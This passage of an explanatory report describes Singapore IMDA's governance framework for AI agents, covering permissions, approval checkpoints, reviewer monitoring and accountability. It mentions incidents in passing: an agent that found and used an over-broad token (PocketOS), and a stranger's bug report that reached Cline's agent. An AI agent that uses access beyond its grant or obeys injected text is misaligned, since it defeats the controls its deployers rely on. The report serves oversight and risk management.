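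A change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations elsewhere, such as a sale or, in the furniture maker's case, a payment. The person assessing the risk therefore has to trace everything that follows from the change.

IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to choose among them. The furniture maker could remove the inbox agent's permission to edit bank details, or keep the permission and instruct the agent to wait until a clerk has phoned the supplier. IMDA generally prefers the first kind of limit, which still works if the agent ignores or misinterprets its instructions.

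Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central list of agents and their permissions makes it easier to withdraw access when an agent is no longer used. Permissions should cover only the task and should expire, unlike the token that the PocketOS agent found. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. But the engineer in Amazon's December incident had broader permissions than expected, so an agent with the same permissions could do too much without breaking this rule.

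One of the case studies added in May describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company, narrowly limits the authority of the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers, so a hostile message cannot make it reveal them.

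### Choosing what a person must approve

IMDA names four reasons to make an agent wait for approval:

| Reason | IMDA's example | For the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Irreversible effects | Making a payment | Releasing the €18,400 |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work | The inbox agent opens payroll records |
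| A limit set by the user | Purchases above a chosen amount | A clerk asks to see any change that affects more than €5,000 |

The list leaves organisations with a lot to decide. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, but a company whose agent answers thousands of customers a day cannot have someone approve each reply, so it has to choose which ones need approval.

IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action if the reviewer is unreachable. It also says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, but these aims can conflict. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, reviewers approved fewer bad requests when the screen showed the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps, which made the requests longer. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write down a reason before they approve or reject.

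To detect automation bias, organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may mean that people approve everything. But, as with Claude Code's prompts, most requests may simply be harmless. Suppose a reviewer sees 800 requests a month and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. The chance of a month with no harmful requests is:

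0.998⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

Even a perfect reviewer would therefore have nothing to reject in about one month in five.

Planting bad requests, like the wrong scores in the recruiting example, is a more direct test. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends it. With 20 planted requests, a reviewer who catches 90% would reject about 18, while one who catches 14% would reject about three. The report also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

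### Dividing responsibility

IMDA suggests that an organisation's senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults.

The framework describes a chain of model developers, platform providers, tool providers, builders of complete agent systems, deployers and end users. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model, Cursor built the agent system, Railway provided the tool and PocketOS was the deployer. IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, but it does not assign fixed shares of responsibility to the others. Deployers are supposed to settle those shares in contracts that cover matters such as security and performance.

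That works best for companies with bargaining power. A firm the size of PocketOS is unlikely to persuade a hosting company to rewrite its standard terms. More realistically, IMDA advises deployers in such cases to consider another supplier or give the agent less access if their supplier doesn't offer narrow permissions or adequate logs.

End users can take responsibility only if they know what the agent does. Organisations should tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if something goes wrong. That contact has to respond, which Michigan's unemployment agency usually failed to do. Employees who use agents in their work also need training in how agents typically fail.

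IMDA warns that these employees may forget how to do the work themselves. This would also weaken oversight, because a company that can no longer process invoices by hand will hesitate to switch off the agent that processes them.

### Testing, gradual rollout and monitoring

The framework advises organisations to test, before deployment, whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. It also advises running each test several times, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. In trials by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent that operates a web browser helped with applications for social assistance, but it often included personal details that the applications did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes assumed that it had to pass on all the information it had. A test that checked only whether the form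 was complete would have missed these unnecessary disclosures.

IMDA then recommends starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, which builds Singapore's digital public services, did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. The second phase adds developers at other agencies, then contractors, and gradually allows approved outside connections. To reduce the number of approvals, GovTech also let agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking. Unlike Utah's agreement with Nolla, IMDA's framework sets no minimum number of cases or passing score for moving to the next stage.

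Once an agent is running, the response to an alert in its logs should depend on the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one may require pausing the agent until someone has looked into it. A new model, a new tool or a change in the business should prompt a review of the whole arrangement. For the furniture maker, that review would need to include the old payment trigger, which nobody had changed.

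### A worked case: IT requests at Dayos

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, uses its own agent to handle employees' IT requests. A new request triggers the agent, which either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted them into three tiers:

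| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the employee confirms the proposed solution |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between programs, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

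If Dayos received 1,000 requests a month, its engineers would review about 300 proposed fixes and handle 100 requests themselves. A reviewer also audits a sample of the tier 1 actions biweekly.

Dayos treats every tier 1 action as reversible, but some are not. If an impostor requests a password reset, Dayos can lock the account again but cannot undo what the impostor has read. Asking the employee to confirm would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. The tiers can also overlap, since access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, but granting access often means changing a permission. If the agent puts a request in the wrong tier, an engineer may never see it unless separate software blocks the action.

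According to Dayos, the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no figures for mistakes, problems found in audits or fixes that engineers rejected, so it shows how to set up tiers but not how well these work.

### When an agent has earned more freedom

Singapore also hosted an international meeting of AI safety researchers in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries then produced a consensus on research priorities, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report's tenth and last principle, on human oversight, is that people should make decisions at points chosen according to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of each action, because they cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer and more complex. Organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

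IMDA likewise considers constant oversight of every agent impractical at scale. IMDA helped organise the meeting and write the report, so this agreement is not independent support for its framework. The tenth principle puts more weight on an agent's record, whereas IMDA's checkpoints depend mainly on an action's possible effects.

A record is most useful for frequent, reversible actions, because evidence builds up quickly and mistakes do little harm, and much less useful for rare, irreversible ones. Suppose the furniture maker's agent proposes 20 changes of bank details a month and a clerk checks them all. After 15 months and 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule used for Utah's pilots, or one wrong account every five months. The provider would probably have replaced the model by then, so part of the record would belong to a different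 agent. The companion report acknowledges that governance has not kept up with how organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

### Chains that cross organisations

When one company's agent interacts with another's, neither company can see or stop the whole chain of actions. Reid and colleagues examine which methods of managing people still work in such systems.

One measure is separation of duties, so that no single person or agent can both start and approve a consequential action. The furniture maker's agent breaks this rule because its edit to the record also releases the payment. Having a clerk confirm the new account with the supplier would separate the two steps. Another measure is to make a named person or body accountable for each agent, including its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Organisations can also keep audit trails and check their suppliers,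 much as they already do.

Approval by a second agent gives weaker protection than approval by a second person. The report cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. An agent may also assume that a request from another agent already has approval, so the agent should check the authority for each sensitive action when it acts.

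Other methods depend on human limits that agents lack. A manager may have time to notice an employee's mistake before it spreads, but agents can pass an error through several systems faster than anyone can respond. Many copies of one agent can share a flaw. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and people may become unable to follow agents' messages.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks for a flight to Sydney without naming a departure airport. An agent that receives the request as free text assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request were a form with an empty airport field, the agent would stop and ask.

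Companies can still misunderstand each other when they use fixed fields. A supplier's agent might mark new bank details as "confirmed" because it has sent them, while the furniture maker's agent takes the word to mean that a person has checked them. Each company's log would look correct on its own. The companies need to agree on what such terms mean and keep records that they can combine after an incident.

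The report also describes a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company cannot cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this, and the buyer could add that check itself. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but the seller or the marketplace would have to accept it, and the seller would be holding stock for a buyer who might withdraw.

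IMDA acknowledges that systems are harder to test when agents cross organisational boundaries, but its main remedies are contracts and information from suppliers. The drug company MSD, another of its case studies, goes further. By default, it doesn't let agents built into other companies' software act outside that software. This prevents many chains from forming but gives up some useful automation. Contracts don't protect a deployer against people who haven't signed them, such as the stranger whose bug report reached Cline's agent, so the deployer has to rely on limits it controls to guard against strangers.

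### A voluntary framework and the evidence for it

IMDA's approval categories, its measures of reviewers' behaviour and the questions Dayos asked are specific enough for a company to adopt with little change. But IMDA mostly writes that organisations "should consider" a measure, and the framework has no penalties. Each organisation also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even when other people would bear the harm. An agency like Michigan's could follow the whole framework and still accept a high rate of false accusations.

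There is little evidence that organisations follow the framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents the framework's case studies as examples of organisations putting it into practice. The May version added 14 case studies from companies and government bodies, and one by IMDA itself. The organisations supplied their own accounts and had little reason to report failures. GovTech began its rollout three months before the framework existed, so its case is not evidence that the framework changed what it did. There appears to be no independent measure of how many organisations use the framework, or of whether those that do have fewer incidents.

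In October 2026 IMDA added a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). Accredited testers could provide the outside evidence that the case studies lack if they publish their results or customers ask to see them.

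Stricter rules may follow. The same month, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital development, said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, CNA reported in *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). In November, Parliament debated a national digital identity infrastructure and who is responsible for AI agents, AsiaOne reported in *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). If that infrastructure covered agents, the furniture maker could check whether a message came from its supplier's agent, but it would still need to know whether anyone at the supplier had authorised the new bank details.
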